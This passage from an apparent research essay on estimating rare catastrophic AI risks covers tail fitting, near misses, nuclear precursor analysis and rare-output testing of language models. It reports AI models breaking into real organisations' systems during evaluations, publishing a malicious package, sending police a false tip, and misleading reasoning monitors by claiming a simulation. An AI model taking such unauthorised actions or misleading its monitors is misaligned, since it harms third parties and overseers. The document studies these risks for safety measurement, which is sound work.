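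Errors in dollar amounts would distort the tail estimate less. If every recorded loss were wrong by a random factor of up to two, a Pareto tail would still have the same index well above the threshold. Even rough estimates of deaths and dollar losses would therefore be more useful than careful scores from 1 to 5. They would still need a correction for missing reports, because a database that captures a larger share of large losses than of small ones will make the tail look too heavy.

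Insurers are concerned that the tail is already changing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, but argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. It contrasts the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2025. This could be right, but the largest loss tends to grow with the number of losses, even if the distribution of loss sizes stays the same. By the same estimate, the total number of incidents roughly quadrupled over those two years. With a tail index of 1, that alone would make the typical largest loss four times as big.

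### Different harms, different tails

Small and large AI harms may have different causes, a problem that better measurements would not solve. The losses from a deepfake fraud depend on how many people the criminals can reach and how much money those people have. The harm from losing control of an AI system would depend on what the system could do, what it had access to and whether anyone could shut it down. Even a thousand fraud cases contain almost no information about these factors.

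Suppose that each year there are 1,000 frauds above $1 million, with a tail index of 2. One in a million of them would exceed $1 billion, or one every 1,000 years. Suppose also that a loss of control causes more than $1 billion of damage once every 50 years on average. A decade of records would contain about 10,000 frauds and, with 82% probability, no such loss of control. The Pareto curve would fit these records well, but its forecast for billion-dollar events would be about 20 times too low.

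*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a more extreme version, in which an AI system causes no harm while some property, such as its computing power or autonomy, stays below a critical value. Once the property passes that value, the system jumps to a new state and the losses can be enormous, so small losses would not help predict large ones.

The model is only a sketch, since Perrier doesn't specify the critical property. The mathematics also has a gap, because the main theorem requires the distance past the critical value to shrink towards zero as losses grow, but in the paper's own example that distance increases. Even without the theorem, the basic concern remains that if catastrophes begin with a sudden change in a system's behaviour, data from before the change may be irrelevant.

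An analyst can fit a separate tail distribution to each kind of harm, but this helps only for harms that have already happened many times. It can also change the estimate considerably. When Clauset and Woodard separated terrorist attacks by weapon and combined the results, their estimated probability of an attack at least as large as 9/11 rose from 35% to 56%.

The argument for pooling terrorist attacks is that their severities form one fairly smooth distribution, even though the weapons, groups and countries differ. Clauset and Woodard take this as a sign that the same processes may produce large and small attacks. AI incidents might show a similar regularity, but checking this would require measured losses from several kinds of AI harm, including some large losses.

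### Borrowing from other hazards

Insurers often have to price risks without a loss history. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies one of their basic models, the compound Poisson process, to advanced AI. In this model, events arrive at random, each causes a loss of random size, and the total loss is the sum of these. But the model needs a distribution of loss sizes first, and no data exist to fit one for AI catastrophes.

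One answer is to borrow a distribution from a similar hazard. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses the example of a warehouse that replaces its picking system with AI-driven robots. The analyst starts from the known performance of ordinary robots and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure with a heavy-tailed loss:

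F_AI = (1 − ε) × F_lookalike + ε × F_extreme.

Experts choose ε, the probability that a task ends in an extreme failure, and how heavy the extreme tail is. The analyst revises both as data arrive. This is a sensible way to estimate routine delays and costs, but estimates of catastrophic harm depend almost entirely on the experts' two choices, which the analyst can correct only slowly. If the experts set ε at 1 in 10,000, the analyst would need to see about 30,000 tasks without an extreme failure to conclude with 95% confidence that ε was set too high.

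The choice of hazard matters just as much. Chen and Wang collected published tail indices for several kinds of loss. The table below adds the index for terrorism and shows what each index would imply for an event 1,000 times the threshold.

| Hazard | Tail index | Chance that an event above the threshold is over 1,000 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 in 63 to 1 in 126 |
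| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 in 63 to 1 in 126 |
| Wildfire suppression costs in Alberta | 0.85 | 1 in 350 |
| Banks' operational losses | 0.7 to 1.2 | 1 in 126 to 1 in 4,000 |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | 1 in 63 to 1 in 32,000 |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 1 in 16,000 |

An analyst who thinks AI catastrophes will resemble nuclear accidents gets a probability more than 100 times higher than one who thinks they will resemble terrorism. This gap is smaller than the uncertainty from having only 20 losses, but more data on nuclear accidents or terrorism would not narrow it.

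The tail of losses from a single hazard can differ between groups of victims. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analysed over 200,000 complaints about cybercrime to the French gendarmerie and found a finite mean, which implies a tail index above 1. The lower indices for cyber losses come partly from 1,579 incidents in a database of operational losses. The difference may arise because the gendarmerie covers rural areas and the outskirts of towns, and many of its complaints come from individuals and small firms, who have less to lose than a multinational. Anyone who uses cyber losses to model AI losses would have to decide which of these groups AI's victims resemble.

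*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, takes a more cautious approach. It uses 10,037 public cyber incidents to check whether its categories of loss are broad enough, and all but one incident fit. It uses the recorded dollar losses only to check that its severity scale is plausible, and does not estimate how often AI agents will cause claims. This is a good use of an incident database because past losses can reveal gaps in an insurance model even when they can't show how often losses will occur.

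*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also questions whether AI agents are simply another cyber risk. It notes that employees fall for phishing, but that developers update AI agents all at once, which nobody does to employees' minds. It predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and almost none for those that cost more.

A curve fitted to individual claims can also miss a catastrophe, because copies of an AI model can fail together. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that every insured company that relies on a failed model may claim at once. If 10,000 companies each lose $100,000, the total loss is $1 billion, even though no single claim is unusually large.

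Insurers can also build a causal model, which traces how an accident could happen and estimates the probability of each step. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers to do this for advanced AI, partly because of their experience with nuclear power. A causal model can give a probability for an accident that has never happened, so it suits loss of control better than a curve fitted to fraud incidents does. But the probabilities of the steps are hard to estimate for AI. Engineers can test how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, but they have no comparable rate for how often an AI system would resist shutdown.

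### Events that leave no record

If an AI system killed everyone, the incident would be missing from any database, even one whose editors had perfect information, because nobody would be left to add it. Anyone who consults a database will therefore find no such incident, whether the annual risk was one in ten or one in a billion.

The zero-failure bound is unreliable for human extinction because it assumes that a failure would have appeared in the record. A database can never contain a human extinction, so the absence of one does not count against a high rate in the way that the absence of other failures would. Fitting a tail to the events that humanity survived doesn't solve this, because the fit would be the same whether the severity distribution extended to extinction or stopped short of it.

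Prevention has a similar but milder effect. Clauset and Woodard note that their data include only attacks that took place, so their probabilities assume that prevention remains as effective as it was. An AI incident record likewise reflects the safeguards and human supervision of its time, and a tail fitted to it would underestimate the probability of extreme harm if those protections weakened.

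## What near misses add

Near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so fields with few disasters to study often rely on them. An airline, for example, can study near collisions between its planes without waiting for a crash. Near misses can make up for the lack of recorded AI catastrophes only if analysts know how often a near miss would turn into a catastrophe, and they can't learn that by counting near misses.

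### Why the count cancels out

The rate of catastrophes can be written as

catastrophe rate = near-miss rate × escalation probability,

where the escalation probability is the chance that a near miss, had it recurred, would have become a catastrophe. Ten near misses a year with an escalation probability of 1 in 1,000 would mean one catastrophe a century.

Suppose a database records n near misses in T years, and none escalated. The near-miss rate is about n/T. The n near misses also amount to n trials without a failure, so the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 3/n on the escalation probability. The upper bound on the catastrophe rate is therefore about

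(n/T) × (3/n) = 3/T,

which is the same as without the near misses. Four years without a catastrophe give a bound of 0.75 a year whether the database holds 40 near misses or 4,000. With 40, there are 10 near misses a year, of which up to 7.5% could escalate. With 4,000 there are 1,000 a year, of which up to 0.075% could.

A better statistical method would not solve this problem. If the number of dangerous events follows a Poisson distribution and each event has the same independent chance of escalating, the number that escalate is statistically independent of the number that do not. Counting the events that do not escalate then provides no information about the rate of those that do, unless the analyst already knows something about the escalation probability.

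Most people feel they know something about how often near misses escalate, which is why a long list of them seems alarming. An engineer might be confident that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 near misses of a certain kind would escalate to a catastrophe. Ten near misses a year would then imply a catastrophe every 10 to 100 years on average. But 1,000 a year would imply at least one catastrophe a year on average, and four years without any would suggest that the engineer's range was wrong. The count is useful here only because the engineer already had an estimate of the escalation probability.

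### Learning the escalation probability from safeguards

One way to estimate the escalation probability is to break it into parts. Suppose three safeguards stand between a near miss and a catastrophe, and each fails once in 20 challenges. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 challenges.

This means far less evidence is needed. Showing directly that fewer than 1 in 8,000 near misses escalate would take about 24,000 near misses without a catastrophe. Testing the three safeguards separately could show it with 60 tests. If each safeguard passes 20 in a row, the 95% upper bound on the product of their failure rates is 1 in 8,000, because safeguards with a higher product would fail at least one of the 60 tests at least 95% of the time.

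The saving depends on independence. In each row of the table below, every safeguard fails once in 20 challenges.

| How the safeguards fail | Chance that all three fail | Catastrophes at 10 near misses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 8,000 | One every 800 years |
| One challenge in 100 defeats all three, otherwise independently | About 1 in 100 | One every 10 years |
| Always together | 1 in 20 | One every 2 years |

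Testing each safeguard separately cannot distinguish between these rows. Ruling out a shared cause that occurs once in 100 challenges takes about 300 challenges that test all three safeguards at once and resemble real ones closely enough to include the shared cause.

Shared causes have disabled carefully designed safeguards before. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire knocked out one reactor's emergency cooling systems, and operators used pumps meant for other purposes to keep its core covered with water. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators.

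The AIID cannot supply safeguards' failure rates, because it usually omits events in which a built-in safeguard worked.

### Precursor analysis in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated how likely near misses were to escalate since 1979, through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts screen the reports that plants must file about equipment failures and other abnormal events. For each serious event, they mark the failed equipment as unavailable in a model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, resulting in damage to the reactor core. An event is a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

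Adding up the results gives an estimate of the accident rate:

core-damage rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / reactor-years,

where p₁ to pₙ are the escalation probabilities of the individual events. The method therefore does not treat all near misses alike. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Nobody was hurt, but the NRC put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. That is as much as 60 events at 1 in 10,000 each.

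The first results came in 1982, when Minarick and Kukielka, working for the NRC, screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. This was surprisingly high, because the government's main safety study, from 1975, had estimated about 0.05 core meltdowns per 1,000 reactor-years.

One such accident happened in those years, at Three Mile Island in 1979. American reactors had run for roughly 430 reactor-years, so the observed rate was about 2.3 per 1,000, which is within the precursor range. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, the chance of any such accident in that time would have been about 2%. But the comparison favors the precursor method, because Three Mile Island was one of the events in its data.

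Later experience is a better test of the 1982 estimate. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another core-damage accident, while the estimate would predict between 8 and 20. Either the estimate was too high or reactors became much safer after Three Mile Island, which led to large changes in equipment and training. We can't tell which from the accident record. We also can't use it to confirm the much lower rates that modern risk models give, because 4,500 reactor-years without an accident only put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year on the rate.

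Even so, the NRC has advantages that AI analysts lack. Reporting to it is mandatory, it knows how many reactors are running, and its models use failure rates for pumps, valves and generators, whose failures engineers have observed many times.

### Heinrich's ratio

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the American insurance official Herbert Heinrich reported that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. If that ratio were fixed, the escalation probability would be 1 in 330, and all this modelling would be unnecessary. A factory could estimate its major injuries by counting its harmless accidents, and halving the harmless accidents would also halve the major injuries.

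Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check the figures. He also meant the ratio to apply to accidents of the same kind. Some stable ratio is plausible for a worker who often slips on the same wet floor, usually gets up unhurt, and might one day break a hip. Safety managers applied the idea to whole workplaces, where minor and major accidents often have different causes. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, transport accidents cause more than a third of deaths at work, but only about one in 20 of the injuries that keep people off work. Overexertion is among the most common causes of injury but kills almost nobody, so a firm could prevent most of its back injuries without changing its death rate.

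An explosion at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and an independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. In 2010, managers were aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig to mark seven years without a lost-time injury when the rig exploded, killing 11 people. These cases show that a low rate of injuries such as trips and falls is weak evidence about the risk of explosions.

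The same caution applies to AI, since fraud and loss of control also have different causes.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Until 2026, there was little public evidence on how often AI agents came close to serious harm. That July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Claude attacked the same company in four of those six runs, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

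The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. These events did some harm, but they are near misses at most against a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

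In August, while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access. It included a fourth incident, from January, that the review had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

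A separate case arose at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. Unusually for AI incidents, all of these counts have a denominator:

| Search | Runs or transcripts | Runs with such actions | Share |
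|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | About 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI's test | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The wider search added one run to the numerator and made the denominator about 3,400 times larger. The apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, even though Claude's behaviour had not changed. Most of the added transcripts probably offered little opportunity for a break-in. The denominator for estimating how often an accidental internet connection leads to an attack would be the number of attack exercises that had such a connection, which is much smaller.

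AISI's figure comes closest to a usable rate, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. But it applies to one exercise, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off, so it can't be meaningfully multiplied by the number of conversations people have with Claude.

The delays show how much the count depends on someone looking:

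| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| Earliest of the first three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. A database that relied on reports from victims or journalists might therefore have recorded none of these events.

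Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups lesser actions into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits on a web tool. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the break-ins and describes them as the cases it has identified "to date". The report is consistent with September's finding of nothing else as severe, since the additional events reported a month later met a lower bar for severity. It gives examples, which are not enough on their own to estimate a rate.

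In a September letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. That count would be valuable, but to turn it into a rate, Congress would also need to know how many runs there were and how thoroughly Anthropic had searched them.

### Replaying a near miss

AI developers, unlike reactor operators, can rerun a near miss. In one of the break-ins, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck rather than a safeguard working.

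Reruns like these estimate an escalation probability directly, and the estimate can be very different from what the original ending suggests. Here, though, escalation means only continuing an attack on one company. Causing $1 billion in damage would take further steps, which the reruns did not measure.

An escalation probability measured on one model could also be badly wrong for its successor. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models were willing in about 30%.

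### Scheming reports on X

*Scheming* means covertly pursuing goals that an AI system's developers or users do not share. To look for it outside laboratories, *Scheming in the wild* collected 3,391,950 posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI along with scheming or a strong reaction and included an image or a shared chat. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420. A stronger one scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, and 895 scored 5 or more. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

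None of the 698 incidents was a catastrophe. By the formula above, up to 3 in 698 such incidents could escalate into one. At a rate of 698 incidents every five months, that allows about seven catastrophes a year. Five months without a catastrophe would give the same bound even if no incidents had been recorded.

The total depends heavily on the cut-off score and the sites searched, neither of which affects how often AI systems scheme. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182, and a cut-off of 7 only 30. Searching Reddit as well would probably have added more incidents, as the researchers expect.

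Growth is more informative than the total, because the researchers used the same search throughout. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. More discussion of AI therefore cannot easily explain the increase. The share of screened posts that became incidents roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

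That share is a fraction of posts, but the exposure that matters is the number of tasks people gave to AI systems. If the use of AI agents also grew about fivefold among people who post on X, the rate per task would not have changed. Users could also have learned from a few widely shared cases to recognise scheming and post screenshots of it. The study is good evidence that people were publicly documenting more of this behaviour, but it does not show whether each task had become riskier.

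### What one near miss can show

A near miss can be valuable even when nobody knows how often such events occur, because it shows how a system can fail. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and operators who misread the situation turned off the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone noticed the valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake, but the company had not passed the warning on to other plants by March 1979, when the same sequence partly melted the core at Three Mile Island.

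Working out how an incident happened requires more detail than a news story usually has. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and information. Cognitive errors come from how the agent interpreted its inputs or acted on them. To test these explanations, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning.

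The PyPI incident has causes in at least two of these groups. The open internet connection and a prompt that set no limits on where to search were contextual factors. The model also made a cognitive error. Early in the run it reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but Anthropic reported that it then took the systems' date, 2026, as a sign that everything was staged. Anthropic looked for a system factor in the model's training but could not identify a single root cause.

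Even with full logs, the first explanation of an incident can be wrong. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts and examining the models' internal activity, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. This matters for prevention because closing the internet connection would fix the operational failure but not the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

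A near miss also shows which safeguard stopped the incident, and sometimes the developer doesn't control that safeguard. Police software flagged the false homicide tip as spam, for reasons officials did not explain, so the tip never reached investigators. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic could not count on either safeguard next time.

Anthropic has since checked which of its safeguards would have worked. The cyber classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked all three main incidents, but three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that new tooling also blocked every case described in the October report. If Anthropic designed the tooling with those cases in mind, this result is weak evidence that it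 would block new ones.

Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or recklessness. The most useful result was that they would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's repeated false statements that it was in a simulation misled them. The same claim had already helped to overcome the model's own restraint, so multiplying the failure rates of these two safeguards would greatly overstate the protection they give together.

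## Using tests to estimate rare failures

An AI developer who runs a test knows how many chances the system had to fail and what happened each time, and can recreate the conditions exactly. Incident databases rarely provide the information needed for any of this. But test results apply only to situations like those in the test, so the test has to resemble real use.

The zero-failure bound limits even a perfectly realistic test. A million test conversations without a failure give an upper bound of 3 failures per million, which is up to 3,000 failures a day in a service with a billion daily conversations. Running a billion test conversations before release would be far too expensive. Researchers therefore try to learn more from each test, either by measuring how close the system came to failing or by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in actual use.

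### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that it usually refuses may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a prompt produces a particular harmful output its elicitation probability. Two prompts that each got a refusal could have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion, and a count of failures would not show the difference.

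Their method has five steps:

1. Draw test prompts from the same distribution as the prompts expected in deployment, and estimate each one's elicitation probability, p.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate S, the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to those ten points. Extreme value theory suggests that the relationship is often close to a line among the highest scores.
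5. Extend the line to the point where S = 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, the highest score to expect among n prompts in deployment. (The paper prints b with the wrong sign.)

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth riskiest 1 in 10,000. A line through those two points gives the following forecast:

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability expected |
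|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, it would probably have seen no failures. Yet according to the forecast, a million prompts will include one that causes a failure about once in 18 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, with prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, so the longest extrapolation was 900-fold. Their baseline fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table shows the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

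| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large errors must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

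For these forecasts, the harmful output was one specific sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. But a model can word the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled hundreds of answers per prompt and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful content. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much higher than those for the specific sentence, which left less room for error on this scale.

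### Why the forecast fails on real prompts

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same generator. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic prompts written by people, taken from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

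One reason is that the test can lack a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment. In another of their experiments, models had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line then described only the ordinary prompts, and drawing it differently would not have helped, because the test contained no information about the attacks. Jones and colleagues used a single instruction to generate all their prompts for a given substance, so those prompts were probably more alike than real ones. This may be why their forecasts erred more often on the high side.

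Schwarzer and Niekum's solution was to fine-tune models so that the forecast from a small test would match the highest risks in a larger set. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password game, and 3.2-fold on WildChat with a version of the fine-tuning designed to change the model as little as possible.

A model trained this way could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from one of the larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. That is reassuring, but the training needed examples of the rare attacks, so it would not help with attacks of a kind nobody has collected.

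### Testing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in a test than they are in reality, then corrects the estimate for the difference. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and a driverless car crashes in one of every 100 such cut-ins but never otherwise. The crash rate is then 1 per million trips, so an engineer simulating ordinary trips would need 50 million to see about 50 crashes.

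The engineer could instead simulate 10,000 trips and include a cut-in on half of them. About 50 of those 5,000 cut-ins would end in a crash. Because cut-ins were 5,000 times as common as on real roads, each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash:

50 × (1/5,000) ÷ 10,000 = 1 per million trips.

In general, the estimate from N tests is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) × Σ p(x)/q(x),

where the sum covers the tests that ended in failure, p(x) is the probability of situation x in real use, and q(x) is its probability in the test. With 50 crashes, the standard error is about 14% of the estimate, the same precision as from 50 million ordinary trips.

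The simulation can't provide p(x). If drivers actually cut in on one trip in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and the test results wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The engineer also has to know which situations are dangerous. Suppose there is debris on the road on one trip in 100,000, and the car crashes half the time when it meets some. The true crash rate is then 6 per million, but there is a 90% chance that 10,000 simulated trips include no debris, in which case the estimate is still about 1 per million. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many repetitions. That does little to make a single test reliable here, because the average is right only if it includes the occasional test with a debris crash, which would give an estimate of about 200 per million.

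### The curse of rarity

Safety-critical events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them. Liu and Feng call this problem the curse of rarity (*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, 2024), and driving researchers have used importance sampling to get around it. In a 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng calculated that if only one moment in a million is informative when training a neural network, random variation from the other moments can make the variance of the learning signal a million times higher than if the engineer had excluded them. This result depends on an assumption that is most plausible early in training. They also warn against keeping only the crashes, since a car has to learn from near misses that it handled well.

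More variables make the problem worse, because the variance of an importance-sampling estimate can grow exponentially with their number. A drive through a city involves many vehicles and pedestrians over a long period, so most earlier tests covered only short scenes with a few road users.

Feng, Yan and colleagues reduced the number of variables that need correcting (*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, 2021). Their simulated traffic behaves normally most of the time, and the software learns when to make a nearby vehicle perform a dangerous manoeuvre. They found that this greatly reduced the miles required without biasing the result. In a follow-up study, they trained the surrounding vehicles only on safety-critical data, so that a car under test meets rare events sooner (Michigan Engineering, 2023). A poster by Liu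 reports an efficiency gain of 1,000 to 100,000 times. With that gain, the 275 million failure-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000.

Other work suggests that gains of this size are realistic for narrow tasks. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) estimated the probability of dangerous cut-ins about 10,000 times faster than plain simulation.

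All these gains only make a test faster at estimating the crash rate in its own simulated traffic. That estimate is correct for real roads only if the simulated drivers make dangerous manoeuvres as often as real drivers do. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* presents a simulator that reproduces real crash rates, types and severities, and describes this realism as a prerequisite for this kind of testing. The paper also notes that people may drive differently around a driverless car, which records of ordinary traffic would not show.

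### Estimating rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on very small models and checked the estimates against the true probabilities. They estimated how often each model would output a particular token (a word or part of a word) when given random inputs from a precisely defined set. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, while the researchers used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the true values.

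Importance sampling was the most accurate method. A second method fitted a curve to the model's internal values and extrapolated to the point where the model would produce the token. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling. Unlike importance sampling, it can give an estimate even when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens and so returns an estimate of zero. Their method usually had the smallest error when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad. When underestimates were much worse, as they would be for a catastrophe, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Treating that tendency as a safety margin would be risky,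 since nobody chose how large the overestimates would be.

Parulekar and Liu's method uses splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. Suppose 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those an endless one. The probability of an endless answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, and a few hundred tests can measure the three steps. But splitting needs intermediate steps to guide the search, so it doesn't work if a model goes straight from normal behaviour to disaster.

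Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access only to the models' text output. They could estimate the probability of extremely long answers, which waste computing power, with as few as 200 tests. Because their prompts were randomly generated strings of tokens rather than questions users would ask, they describe the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour happens in deployment.

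Jones and colleagues' method relies on one fixed harmful sentence, a weakness that Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) removed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and reweighted the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights.

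Their results also show that a single answer per question is a poor guide to risk. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it answered each once with its most likely words. Across 10,000 attempts per question, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the questions. Testing only one wording can be even more misleading. For one question about spreading xenophobia, an ordinary rephrasing raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%.

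Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the highest risk among unseen questions. Their task was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues faced, because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and contained rephrasings of the same questions.

Failures often cluster, which makes importance sampling more efficient. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in simple maths problems. In one problem, about 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. By learning where errors cluster and testing there more often, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs to measure an error rate. They had to leave out combinations of problem and model with too few errors to study. A catastrophe that has never happened would present the same problem.

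### Replaying real conversations before release

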